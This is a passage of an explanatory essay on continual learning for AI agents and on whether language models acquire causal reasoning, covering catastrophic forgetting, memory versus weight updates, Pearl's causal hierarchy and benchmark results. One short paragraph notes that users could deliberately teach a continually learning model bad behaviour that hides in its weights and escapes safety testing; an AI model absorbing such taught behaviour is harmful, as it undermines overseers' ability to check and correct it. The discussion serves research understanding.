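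Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), thinks the whole field has gone in the wrong direction. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that all learning is continual and that it is strange to need a special term for it. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that constantly learn from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. This is a good argument for learning after deployment, but it doesn't by itself show that the learning has to happen in the weights, because an agent can also update an approximation in a file.

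### How a new lesson damages an old one

The main reason developers don't keep training their models on each day's experience is that training on something new tends to damage what the model already knows.

The shop agent's time problem shows how this happens. The agent has to subtract four hours from times in the database, but nothing from times that come from a customer's phone. Suppose a tiny network has to learn this, and calculates the number of hours to subtract as

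hours = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is always 1, while x₂ is 1 for a phone and 0 for the database. Training starts with the database. Since x₂ is 0 there, only w₁ affects the answer, and training raises w₁ to 4.

Next, the network trains on phones. It answers 4 when the correct answer is 0, so its error is 4. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the weight's input:

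new weight = old weight − 0.25 × error × input

The developer chooses the step size, here 0.25. Both inputs are 1, so both weights fall by 1, and further steps lower them again.

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Answer for database (correct: 4) | Answer for phone (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the database | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After one step on phones | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| After two steps on phones | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
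| After many steps on phones | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weights that would suit both | 4 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

The network now handles phones correctly but subtracts only two hours from the database's times. The last row shows that it could have handled both correctly. The phone examples contain no information about the database, so the method lowered both weights equally, although only w₂ was safe to change. In a large model, each weight contributes to a huge number of tasks, so an update can harm performance on tasks nobody thought to check. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago.

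Replay limits the damage by mixing old examples into the new training. In the tiny network, each database example would raise w₁ again whenever the answer fell below 4, and the weights would settle at 4 and −4. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists replay among the four main families of methods. The drawback of replay is that someone has to store the old examples and keep spending compute to train on them. If no one has stored them, an older copy of the model can generate substitutes.

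Sparse updates change only a few weights, ideally ones that earlier tasks don't depend on. If the developer freezes w₁, training lowers w₂ to −4 and both answers are correct. Choosing which weight to freeze is easy here because w₂ plainly has nothing to do with the database. In a real network it is hard to tell which weights are safe to change, so some methods penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks instead of freezing them.

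A developer can also freeze the whole original network and add new weights beside it. The most common version is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable layers. This protects the original network, but training on a later task can still overwrite what the added layers learned from an earlier one. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated robot adapted to five environments in turn. With LoRA, adapting to later environments lowered success in earlier ones by 11.4 points on average. With a growing memory that stored a separate correction for each situation, the drop was 0.5 points. The environments were all variations on familiar tasks, so the test doesn't show that the method would work for a completely new skill.

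Preventing all forgetting would be a mistake. When the shop's database switched to New York time, the agent needed to stop subtracting four hours, and a method that protected the old rule would have made this harder. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes the tradeoff mathematically. Old knowledge gives a learner a head start on a new task, but if retaining it biases the answers, retention eventually does more harm than good.

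Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small share of little-used units in a network. The 2024 paper that introduced it, by Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, was mainly about a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. His claim about forgetting therefore goes further than the paper's evidence.

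### Four kinds of change

Whether an agent needs new weights may depend on how its world changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four kinds of change and eight methods. Nearly all of the experiments used a small model, Qwen3-8B.

| Method | What it does | Where the lesson is kept |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the model's instructions in light of its mistakes and keeps the best version | Context window |
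| ACE | Maintains a playbook of lessons | Context window |
| SFT | Trains on correct answers | Weights |
| SDFT | Trains on new material while pulling the model towards its previous answers | Weights |
| GRPO | Has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the better attempts | Weights |
| SDPO | Trains the model to prefer its high-scoring attempts to its low-scoring ones | Weights |
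| Cartridges | Compresses material into a small trained block, which the unchanged model reads like part of its context | Outside the original weights |
| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights for each input, then resets them | Weights, briefly |

The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology. ACE showed the same pattern less severely. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The model learned little with Cartridges or In-place TTT.

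GEPA may have done so much worse than training the weights partly because it had to fit everything into a single set of instructions, while each subject required a different answer format and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A scaffold could keep separate instructions for each subject and choose between them, much as Cheng and colleagues' agent kept separate memories for different families of faults. Harrington and colleagues did not test such a scaffold.

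One test, built by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, required methods to learn facts that had changed without losing those that hadn't. Some methods seemed to greatly harm recall of the unchanged facts. SDFT's score on them fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. GEPA learned the most new facts but also lost some old ones.

In an appendix to the same paper, Harrington and colleagues largely withdraw the finding about damage. Many of the apparent changes were only edits to wording or formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. When they fixed both problems, SDFT no longer harmed the model's knowledge of the unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones either. GRPO did best, reaching about 0.22 on the last month's changes without harming knowledge of the unchanged facts. SDPO also reached 0.22.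 Both are tiny gains over the untrained model's 0.17. One reason may be that the tested changes weren't in the training data. The paper lists the 50 changed facts in each test separately from the 500 in training, and if the two sets don't overlap, no method could do much better than guess.

None of the eight methods could look anything up, either. If a town elects a new mayor, a scaffold that fetches the current article will usually answer correctly without retraining the model. Unannounced changes are harder for both approaches. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that successfully writing new facts into a model does not show that an agent would notice a change on its own.

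The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Any single report provides very little evidence about this, so a method has to accumulate weak evidence and ignore a lot of noise. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting future years. Cartridges stayed at 55 to 58 per cent throughout, and SDFT rose from near 50 to about 62 per cent on future years.

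The 62 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. The last future year available was 2020, with only 50 test reports, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in 17. GEPA's failure is more informative. Its instructions filled up with general advice about financial analysis, which supports the view that some regularities are hard to put into words.

**The agent's own actions.** In the last test, an agent worked in web applications such as Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. For example, it had to create a label, rename it and apply the renamed label to a particular email. An ACE playbook raised the success of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. SFT raised Qwen3-8B's success from zero to 40 per cent, but the model still completed only 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains. Both approaches helped, but one can't rank them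 from these figures because the models differed and Qwen3-8B learned from recordings of a stronger agent instead of its own experience.

Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods are insufficient for most kinds of change. This is fair for the two methods they tested, but scaffolds can do much more. Neither method kept a full record of past attempts, the most successful design on Continual Learning Bench. The results support storing skills in the weights, along with patterns too subtle to write down, but they give much less reason to store individual facts there.

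### Records, new weights and both together

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested the scaffold more fairly by including the full record. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four settings, including a software project and a database. The model attempted each task 16 times before learning from it, and only these attempts counted, so a good score showed that earlier tasks had helped with later ones. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five task orders. "Records" means keeping one successful attempt per task in the context window until the space ran out, and "new weights" means training a LoRA module with GRPO.

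| | Software project | Everyday apps | Simulated laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| New weights only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Records only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Records alone raised success by 20.6 points, and new weights alone raised it by 8.2. Adding new weights to the records gained only another 2.2 points on average and made the agent slightly worse with everyday apps. When the records also included failed attempts, adding new weights gained 6.3 points and helped in all 20 comparisons. A different method of changing the weights, which trains the model to imitate what it would have said with hindsight, left average success slightly below that of the model that learned nothing.

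With records in its context, the model spent much less time exploring. It already had information about how the apps worked and where to find things, so it needed fewer searches. But it also skipped checks it still needed. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running any test queries. When Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained the weights, the model resumed these checks while still avoiding most of the needless exploration.

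In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. An agent with records alone asked each of the three roommates for $31.25 and submitted its work immediately. An agent with records and new weights calculated the correct share, $29.75, and confirmed that all three requests had gone out before it submitted. The first agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and the second in all 16.

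This is some of the best support for Patel's objection. The records gave the agent knowledge about the environment, but it seems to have learned the habit of checking from training. Mirtaheri and colleagues say they have not shown that the checks caused the better scores. They also did not test whether writing "always check before submitting" in the agent's instructions would work as well.

The experiment was also short, with 21 to 44 tasks in each setting, whereas an agent that works for a year would have far more records than fit into its context window. The database setting had the most tasks and was the only one where new weights alone did as well as records alone. That may be a coincidence, but one would expect the weights to matter more as experience accumulates.

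### Training a model on what it writes for itself

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, but much of what an agent experiences comes without one. Two recent methods try to turn text directly into lasting knowledge by having the model write its own training material.

The earlier one is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of things that follow from the passage. A copy of the model then trains on this text and answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If the copy does better than before, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar self-edits. The model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 47 per cent after training on SEAL's self-edits.

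That is still fewer than half of the questions, which the model could have answered much more easily with the passage in its context. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) name three further limits in *Language Models Need Sleep*. Each self-edit requires a separate round of training, so the method can try only a few. Repeated self-edits may cause catastrophic forgetting. And the model can write only from what it already knows, so it is unlikely to make unexpected connections.

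Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose a different approach, modelled on human sleep. Their network has several blocks of weights that update at different speeds. One block might change every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. The fast block absorbs recent experience but soon overwrites it, so the system has to move anything worth keeping to the slower block first. It does this while the model takes in no new input:

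1. The system works out the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet. The model as it stands becomes the teacher.
2. The system adds a small set of new weights to the slower block. This enlarged model, with the fast block already updated, becomes the student.
3. The teacher generates text, and the student trains to give the same predictions. Only the new weights change, which protects older knowledge.
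4. The student also practises continuing the teacher's text and earns a reward for matching its meaning and wording. If the teacher's continuation is 20 tokens long and the student's needs five changes to match it, the reward for wording is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.
5. The system applies the update to the fast block and clears out the small modules that earlier rounds of sleep had added there.

A second phase, called dreaming, works much like SEAL. The model writes practice text, trains separate copies of itself on the most promising pieces, and rewards the pieces that improve performance. The system also activates a randomly chosen part of the network while the model writes, to encourage unusual combinations. ChatGPT's dreaming is unrelated and does not change the model's weights.

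Behrouz and colleagues tested the first phase by itself on models with 3 and 8 billion weights. The models had to sort texts into categories, such as types of banking enquiry, with new categories arriving over time. In their charts, their network has the highest accuracy on all three sets of texts, ahead of a model that relied on its context window, a method that penalizes changes to important weights, and a method that uses a separate program to learn the categories. Their network also did better than in-context learning at answering questions about long documents.

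Sorting texts is much simpler than learning a job, though, and the network needs more active weights after each round of sleep. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the group's earlier work on blocks that update at different speeds was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He also said that systems with several learning parts become hard to control because nobody can tell which part made a mistake. Sutton and Javed would object to both SEAL and sleep because they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and want agents to learn from the world.

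### Fast notes and slow weights

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, argue that an agent needs both kinds of learning. In their design, the agent immediately stores experiences in a long-term memory outside the model and retrieves them when they are relevant. Periodically, when idle, the agent replays these memories and trains the model on what they have in common. It can then discard or compress some of them.

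They compare this to the human brain, where the hippocampus quickly records particular experiences and the cortex gradually extracts general knowledge from them. Jon's case only partly fits this account, because his general knowledge grew despite his damaged hippocampus. But it grew slowly, as one would expect if the hippocampus normally helps the cortex learn.

They argue against relying on notes alone, raising much the same objections about long contexts and growing stores as Pink and colleagues, and adding that a model with fixed weights cannot adapt to a fundamental change in its tasks. They also argue against relying on weights alone, because of catastrophic forgetting. The paper sets out a position and a plan but doesn't report a working system.

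People who think better notes and longer contexts will suffice can point to the table above, where records accounted for most of the improvement, and to *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), which describes a model that learns new categories without weight updates. Before deployment, its developers train it to learn from labelled examples in general. After that, they only add examples of each new category to a store, which the model reads when it classifies something. Nothing overwrites the old examples, so the model doesn't suffer catastrophic forgetting.

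Continual Learning Bench suggests that notes still need to improve as a way for agents to learn. Asawa and colleagues divide each agent's gain into what it carries over when circumstances change and what it learns afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes file was the best at carrying knowledge over but adapted poorly to new information. Agents with the full history adapted faster, though GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing. No agent learned much on a set of medical studies, even though experts had judged that the tasks contained a learnable pattern. None of these agents could change its weights, so the benchmark doesn't show whether that would have helped.

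On this evidence, the middle position is more plausible for agents that work for months or years, though it is supported more by argument than by results. So far, external memory has produced larger gains with less risk. Adding weight updates has improved results slightly further, mostly in small models and short experiments.

Developers also have a safety reason to be cautious. They test a model's safety before they release it, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that those tests may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning. Users could also deliberately teach it bad behaviour. A bad lesson in the weights is much harder to find and remove than a bad entry in a notes file, which a person can read and edit.

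Even if this research fully succeeded, it would not put episodic memory into the weights. Dorovatas and colleagues want the slow updates to produce general knowledge, not memories of individual events, and Behrouz and colleagues describe memory consolidation in people as losing detail. After enough practice, the shop's agent might convert the database's times correctly without notes, but it would still have to check the log if the owner asked what it had changed on Monday and what it had tried first.

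## Whether causal reasoning emerges from training

Training cannot give a model a memory of something that has yet to happen, but it could in principle teach the model about causes. The reasons surgery works on kidney stones, for example, are the same as they were last year, and people have written a great deal about them. Some researchers still doubt that models learn causes from text. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) list causality, along with embodiment, symbol grounding and memory, as a problem to solve before language models can reach human-level general intelligence. They say that the models' knowledge is generally limited to observed patterns and misses the principles behind them. Judea Pearl argues mathematically for a similar conclusion, starting from the difference between seeing and doing.

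### Kidney stones and Pearl's three levels

A 1986 British medical paper, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. It counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Here treatment A is open surgery and treatment B is a less invasive operation.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
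|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than B with both small and large stones, yet B did better overall. This happened because large stones are harder to treat and surgeons tended to use A for them. Three quarters of A's patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of B's.

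The lowest level of Pearl's ranking is association, which covers what to expect after seeing something. If a nurse knows only that a patient had treatment B, she should put his chance of success at 83 per cent, because the choice of B is evidence that his stones were small.

The next level is intervention. Suppose the hospital wants to know what would happen if it gave everybody the same treatment. The treatment would then no longer be evidence of the size of the stones, so the hospital has to use the mix of sizes among all 700 patients, of whom 51 per cent had small stones. Gutmann (2025), in *Actions and their Effects*, works out the answer:

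P(success | do(A)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

P(success | do(B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

The hospital should therefore prefer A, at least if success is all that matters. But this calculation assumes that stone size affected the choice of treatment and that the treatment did not affect stone size, and neither fact is in the table.

At another hospital with exactly the same numbers, doctors might have chosen the treatment by tossing a coin. The rows of this hospital's table record whether the patient had low or high blood pressure a month after treatment. Treatment B may work partly by lowering blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure would remove some of the benefit the hospital wants to measure. This hospital should therefore use the overall figures and prefer B, while the first hospital should choose the other treatment despite having an identical table.

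The highest level is the counterfactual, such as whether treatment B would have worked for a man with large stones after treatment A failed. Among patients with large stones, A fails for 27 per cent and B works for 69 per cent. B could work for everyone whom A fails, or only for people whom A would also have helped. Both possibilities fit the figures, so the man's chance of success with B could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A perfect experiment would not narrow this range, for the same reason as in Nayebi's pill example.

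One can answer such questions with a full description of the mechanisms. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) give an invented example in which some patients went without a drug. They calculate that the drug would have saved about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died, and would have killed about 90 per cent of those who lived.

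### Why more data might not help

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl states the rule behind these examples, which is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim's group proved a precise version, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost any causal system, the facts at one level leave some questions at the next level up unanswered. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

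The proof for observation and intervention takes any system whose variables depend on each other and builds a second system in which a single hidden factor determines them all. In the kidney stone case, some unknown fact about each patient would determine the size of his stones, the treatment he gets and whether it works. If each kind of patient occurs in the right proportion, the second system produces the same table. But changing the treatment in the second system doesn't affect the outcome, so either operation succeeds for 80 per cent of patients. Nobody could tell the two systems apart by observing more patients.

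Bareinboim and colleagues point out in a footnote that extra computing power does not help either. This looks like a serious problem for anyone who expects causal reasoning to emerge with scale. During ordinary training, a language model only receives text. It never changes anything in the world and observes the result, so its data seem purely observational, however much text it receives.

Pearl says that a machine learning system which optimizes some property of its observed data, "making no reference to the world outside the data", remains at the level of association (quoted in Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*). On this view, neither a larger model nor a better training objective would get it past that level.

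But the theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Bareinboim's group warn that it is not a general impossibility result, since a few assumptions about the system are often enough to infer the effects of interventions from observations. Gutmann's calculation does this with one assumption about the size of the stones.

The theorem also compares seeing and doing for the same variables, whereas a language model passively observes the words people write, and those words can report interventions on other variables. If it reads that doctors randomly assigned patients to two treatments and that 83 per cent recovered with one of them, it has learned the result of an intervention on patients. Lampinen and colleagues make this point about scientific papers, whose experimental data are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. They add that the internet contains many descriptions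 of people debugging software, including what they tried, what happened and why.

### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that text offers a "loop hole" in the theorem. But they think a language model that answers causal questions correctly is reciting causal facts that people discovered.

Zečević's group uses altitude and temperature as an example. A scientist could measure both in many towns and infer from the data that going higher makes it colder. A model can get the same answer from Wikipedia without measuring anything. The group considers only the scientist's route to be understanding in the usual sense. Texts also contain mistakes, which would explain why models are sometimes right about causes and sometimes wrong.

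"Causal Parrots" introduces a causal model whose variables are facts about another causal model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per person, with a correlation of 0.79, plausibly because wealth increases both. The statement "wealth affects chocolate and prizes, and chocolate does not affect prizes" can itself be treated as data. Anyone who reads it can infer that handing out chocolate will not produce more prizewinners. So an observation about what people write can answer a question about an intervention in the world.

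Zečević and colleagues conjecture that models answer causal questions correctly only when the relevant fact was in the training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. Proving this would require finding where the causal facts in the training data came from and showing that they are the best answers under the training objective. They describe both tasks as infeasible or at least extremely difficult, so they leave the conjecture unproven and test only how well models answer causal questions.

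Zečević's group tested models that are now very old. On 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, GPT-3 got 45 per cent right and GPT-4 got all of them. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 got 61 per cent right and GPT-4 got 92 per cent. The group notes that GPT-4 may have seen these questions in training, because some had already been published in the group's earlier work. GPT-4 did no better than the earlier models at reproducing known causal diagrams.

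Another of their tests fits the conjecture less well. They replaced the variables in short causal chains with invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 answered all six of these questions correctly without being shown any examples, while GPT-3 got none right. GPT-4 made its two mistakes on the other nine questions, which used real things like melting ice, because it brought in outside information. Its training data presumably contained nothing about what a quab causes, so it must have applied a general pattern to new words.

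Six questions are far too few to settle anything. Someone could also call the pattern itself parroted, but that would make the conjecture much weaker. Schoolchildren also learn from others that causes form chains, and we don't say they are reciting when they apply this to a new case. Zečević's group itself counts a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer, wherever the answer came from. The important disagreement is therefore about questions whose answers nobody has written down.

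### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen's group tested whether a system could learn to be a scientist purely from records of other people's experiments.

Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, with causal links that change in every episode. The agent can first set each variable in turn and observe how the others change. It then has to make a given variable as large as possible. If setting D raised E a lot and setting A hardly affected it, an agent whose goal is to maximize E should usually set D.

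The agent learned only by imitating an expert who always explored properly and then took the best action, so it never experimented during training. The training examples left out every system in which variable D influenced variable E, even indirectly. Lampinen's group then tested the agent on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E.

The agent achieved close to the best possible reward in these tests. It matched the expert's choices better than several simpler strategies did, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. It had evidently learned a way to find causes that worked for a link it had never seen.

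A harder version had ten variables, and a cue showed which five mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations absent from its training data.

These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The agent learned a strategy from passive data, then used it to learn the causal links of each new system by intervening. When it could only observe at test time, the strategy was not enough to learn those links. The theorem therefore limits a model that has no reports of interventions and cannot act, but most models now in use have such reports and can act through tools.

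Lampinen's group also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. In a text game, one property of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change an object's properties to find out which one mattered. It first read four example games in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two, then played games in which it was the third.

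Chinchilla succeeded in these games only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Without explanations or reasoning, it still did fairly well when the answer was one of the two familiar properties, but not when it was the third. This suggests that the model needed help to work out what the examples had in common.

Explanations also mattered for agents that learned from ambiguous data. In one experiment, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the agents couldn't tell which property earned the reward. Some agents also learned to predict explanations about shape, and others explanations about texture. When the unique properties no longer coincided, each group chose objects by the property its explanations had described. Text contains many explanations of this kind, which can supply an assumption that the observations lack.

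These are small, tidy systems with no feedback loops, a limited choice of experiments and an expert who never makes a mistake. The researchers also selected the examples for Chinchilla by how well they worked on the two familiar properties. They expect models that also learn from their own actions to be more reliable than models that only watch. Still, one success refutes the claim that passive training can never produce a general method for discovering causes.

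### Tests of language models

A correct answer to a causal question can come from remembering a fact, calculating, or discovering a cause in data. Two well-known tests from 2023 are designed to rule out remembering.

*CLadder*, by Jin, Chen and colleagues, contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal diagram in words and gives the probabilities, and a program calculates the right answer. Some scenarios agree with common sense, some contradict it and others use made-up words.

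GPT-4 answered about 62 per cent of the questions correctly, when guessing would give about 50. It reached 70 per cent with a prompt that told it to identify the diagram, write down the question formally and only then calculate. Its scores on sensible, absurd and made-up stories were within about three points of each other. If it had mainly been relying on memorised facts, it should have done much worse on the absurd stories, so it seems to have been bad at the calculation.

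Jin, Liu and colleagues built the other test, Corr2Cause, for their paper *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* It gives a model a list of correlations between lettered variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C, but not with each other. If there are no hidden causes and no effects that exactly cancel out, A and B must both be causes of C. If C caused either of them, A and B would normally correlate too.

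Each model's F1 score combines the share of valid claims that it accepts with the share of its accepted claims that are valid. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, and the best of 17 models scored 33, while random guessing scores about 20. Further training on similar problems raised some small models' scores above 90. But these models did much worse on problems with renamed variables or rephrased questions, so they had learned the form of the problems more than how to solve them.

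The tests in this section give evidence of different abilities:

| Test | What the model gets | What success is evidence of | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known causal diagrams (Zečević and colleagues) | Names of real things | Recalled causal facts | Calculation and discovery |
| Chains of invented words (Zečević and colleagues) | Stated causal links | Applying a rule to new names | Probabilities and discovery |
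| CLadder | A diagram and probabilities | Correct calculation | Finding the diagram |
| Corr2Cause | A list of correlations | Inferring a diagram from statistics | Raw data and experiments |
| Text game (Lampinen and colleagues) | A choice of experiments | Discovery by intervention | Large or noisy systems |

The scores on CLadder and Corr2Cause predate the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar tested two families of such models, OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R series, on Corr2Cause. They did much better than earlier models. Dividing the problem into stages improved the results further, making them nearly three times as good as those of conventional methods.

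Counterfactual questions remained hard for the reasoning models of 2025. *Executable Counterfactuals*, by Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, poses them as computer programs, so that the answer depends on the code and not on facts about the world. In a simplified example, a program outputs 2x + r, and the model is given x but not r. If the output was 10 when x was 3, what would it have been if x had been 5? The model has to infer that r was 4, keep it fixed, change x and calculate 14. An interventional question is easier because the model does not have to infer a hidden value first.

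Models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were 25 to 40 per cent less accurate on the counterfactual questions than on the interventional ones. Both are well over a year old, so this is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But it shows that a model can predict the effects of interventions well and still be much worse at counterfactuals, even when given all the relevant rules.

### Looking for a world model inside the network

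Researchers can also look for an implicit causal model in a network's activity. The best-known example uses Othello, a board game where players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules.

After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network suggested an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions. It did almost as well when the researchers removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, so it could not simply have memorized them.

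Li's group then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the contents of each square from the main network's activity. The probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when the main network was untrained. This shows that the trained network's activity contained information about the board, but not that the network used it.

To test that, they changed the network's activity so that the probe would read a different disc on one square. The network's predictions then changed to fit the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the intervention. This is good evidence that the network has an implicit world model and uses it to make its predictions.

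Othello is an unusually favourable case, though. Its rules involve no chance, the list of moves determines the whole board, and the moves in the training games were random. Because of this randomness, no hidden factor influenced both the choice of a move and what followed, so the training data was close to a record of randomized experiments.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict each planet's next position almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and looked for a formula that matched its force predictions.

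The formula derived from the network had no physical meaning, and it differed between samples of solar systems. If the network had learned Newton's law, the formula should have been F = Gm₁m₂/r², in which the force grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance. A simple method with access to the true masses and positions did recover Newton's law after the same extra training.

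The network had apparently learned shortcuts that work for predicting orbits. One can predict an orbit from its shape, as Kepler did before Newton, without knowing what produces it. But somebody who knows only the shape can't work out what would happen if the sun became twice as heavy. In Pearl's terms, the network was excellent at association but had not learned what intervention requires.

Similarly, Vafa's group found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards as the same if the boards allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the results of Li's group, because a network may represent most of the board and still rely on a cruder summary when it learns something new. Both results also fit the theorems on what capable agents must know, which require an agent to know only the distinctions its tasks test. A network can predict orbits without knowing the law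 of gravity, and it can sometimes predict a legal move without knowing the whole board.

The planet network was small and was trained only on orbits, so its failure does not show that a large language model would fail in the same way. A language model's training data includes Newton's law, but good scores on physics exams do not show whether the model uses the law when nobody mentions gravity.

### Scale or reinforcement learning

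The evidence that causal reasoning emerges from scale alone is poor. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3 on the causal chains, but the two models differed in their data and later training as well as in size, and GPT-4 may have seen some of the questions. Scale reliably lowers training error, but Vafa's results show that even almost perfect predictions do not guarantee a correct causal model, so lower error is not enough evidence that one has emerged.

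The case for reinforcement learning is stronger because some experiments compare it directly with other training. Vashishtha's group trained Qwen models on counterfactual programs with one kind of structure, then tested them on programs with another kind and on mathematical word problems. Training the models to imitate stronger models' written reasoning improved their answers on familiar programs but made them worse at the word problems. Reinforcement learning improved both, making the models 1.5 to 2 times as accurate on the programs.

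*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) compares the same two kinds of training on probability questions about causal diagrams, using Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on new questions, but only for some combinations of model size and training questions. Reinforcement learning helped when the model could already reason fairly well about such problems, and it did so by reducing mistakes in the intermediate calculations. So it seems to strengthen an ability that earlier training has to provide in part, and size matters because smaller models start with less of that ability.

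In all these experiments, the model calculates an answer from a given diagram or program, and a computer can check the result. They do not show that reinforcement learning teaches a model to discover unknown causes. It might, since an agent that learns by trial and error sees the results of its own interventions, but a model that practises only on written problems does not.

The evidence does not fit Qureshi and colleagues' claim that the limits on causal reasoning are architectural. Ordinary networks have learned to experiment, to apply causal rules to new words and to track an Othello board without a built-in causal module. Their reliability in unfamiliar systems remains doubtful. A good test would let a model choose its own experiments on a system that nobody has written about, then ask it to predict the effect of an intervention it has not tried.

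## Causal reasoning supplied by tools

Statisticians had programs for calculating the effects of interventions long before capable language models existed. A scaffold can let a model call these programs, so the model need not be good at the calculation itself. For example, *Causal-Copilot* (2025) describes an agent that chooses from more than 20 methods for finding causes and estimating effects, then sets up and runs the ones it chose.

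### The kidney stones in a pipeline

Suppose a hospital gives such an agent the records of the 700 kidney stone patients and asks which treatment would work better if everybody got it.

1. The model names the variables. From the question and the column headings it picks out the treatment (A or B), the outcome and the size of the stones.
2. The model proposes a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. It draws an arrow from size to treatment, because surgeons tend to choose A for large stones, and arrows from both size and treatment to the outcome.
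3. A program checks whether the data can answer the question if the graph is right. Here they can, if one compares patients with stones of the same size, so the program returns P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | treatment, size) × P(size), where the sum runs over small and large stones.
4. A statistical routine fills in the formula. The result matches Gutmann's, with A 5.4 points ahead, and comes with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.2 to 11.9.
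5. The scaffold puts this result into the model's context window. The model answers that A is probably better, but that 700 patients are too few to be sure.

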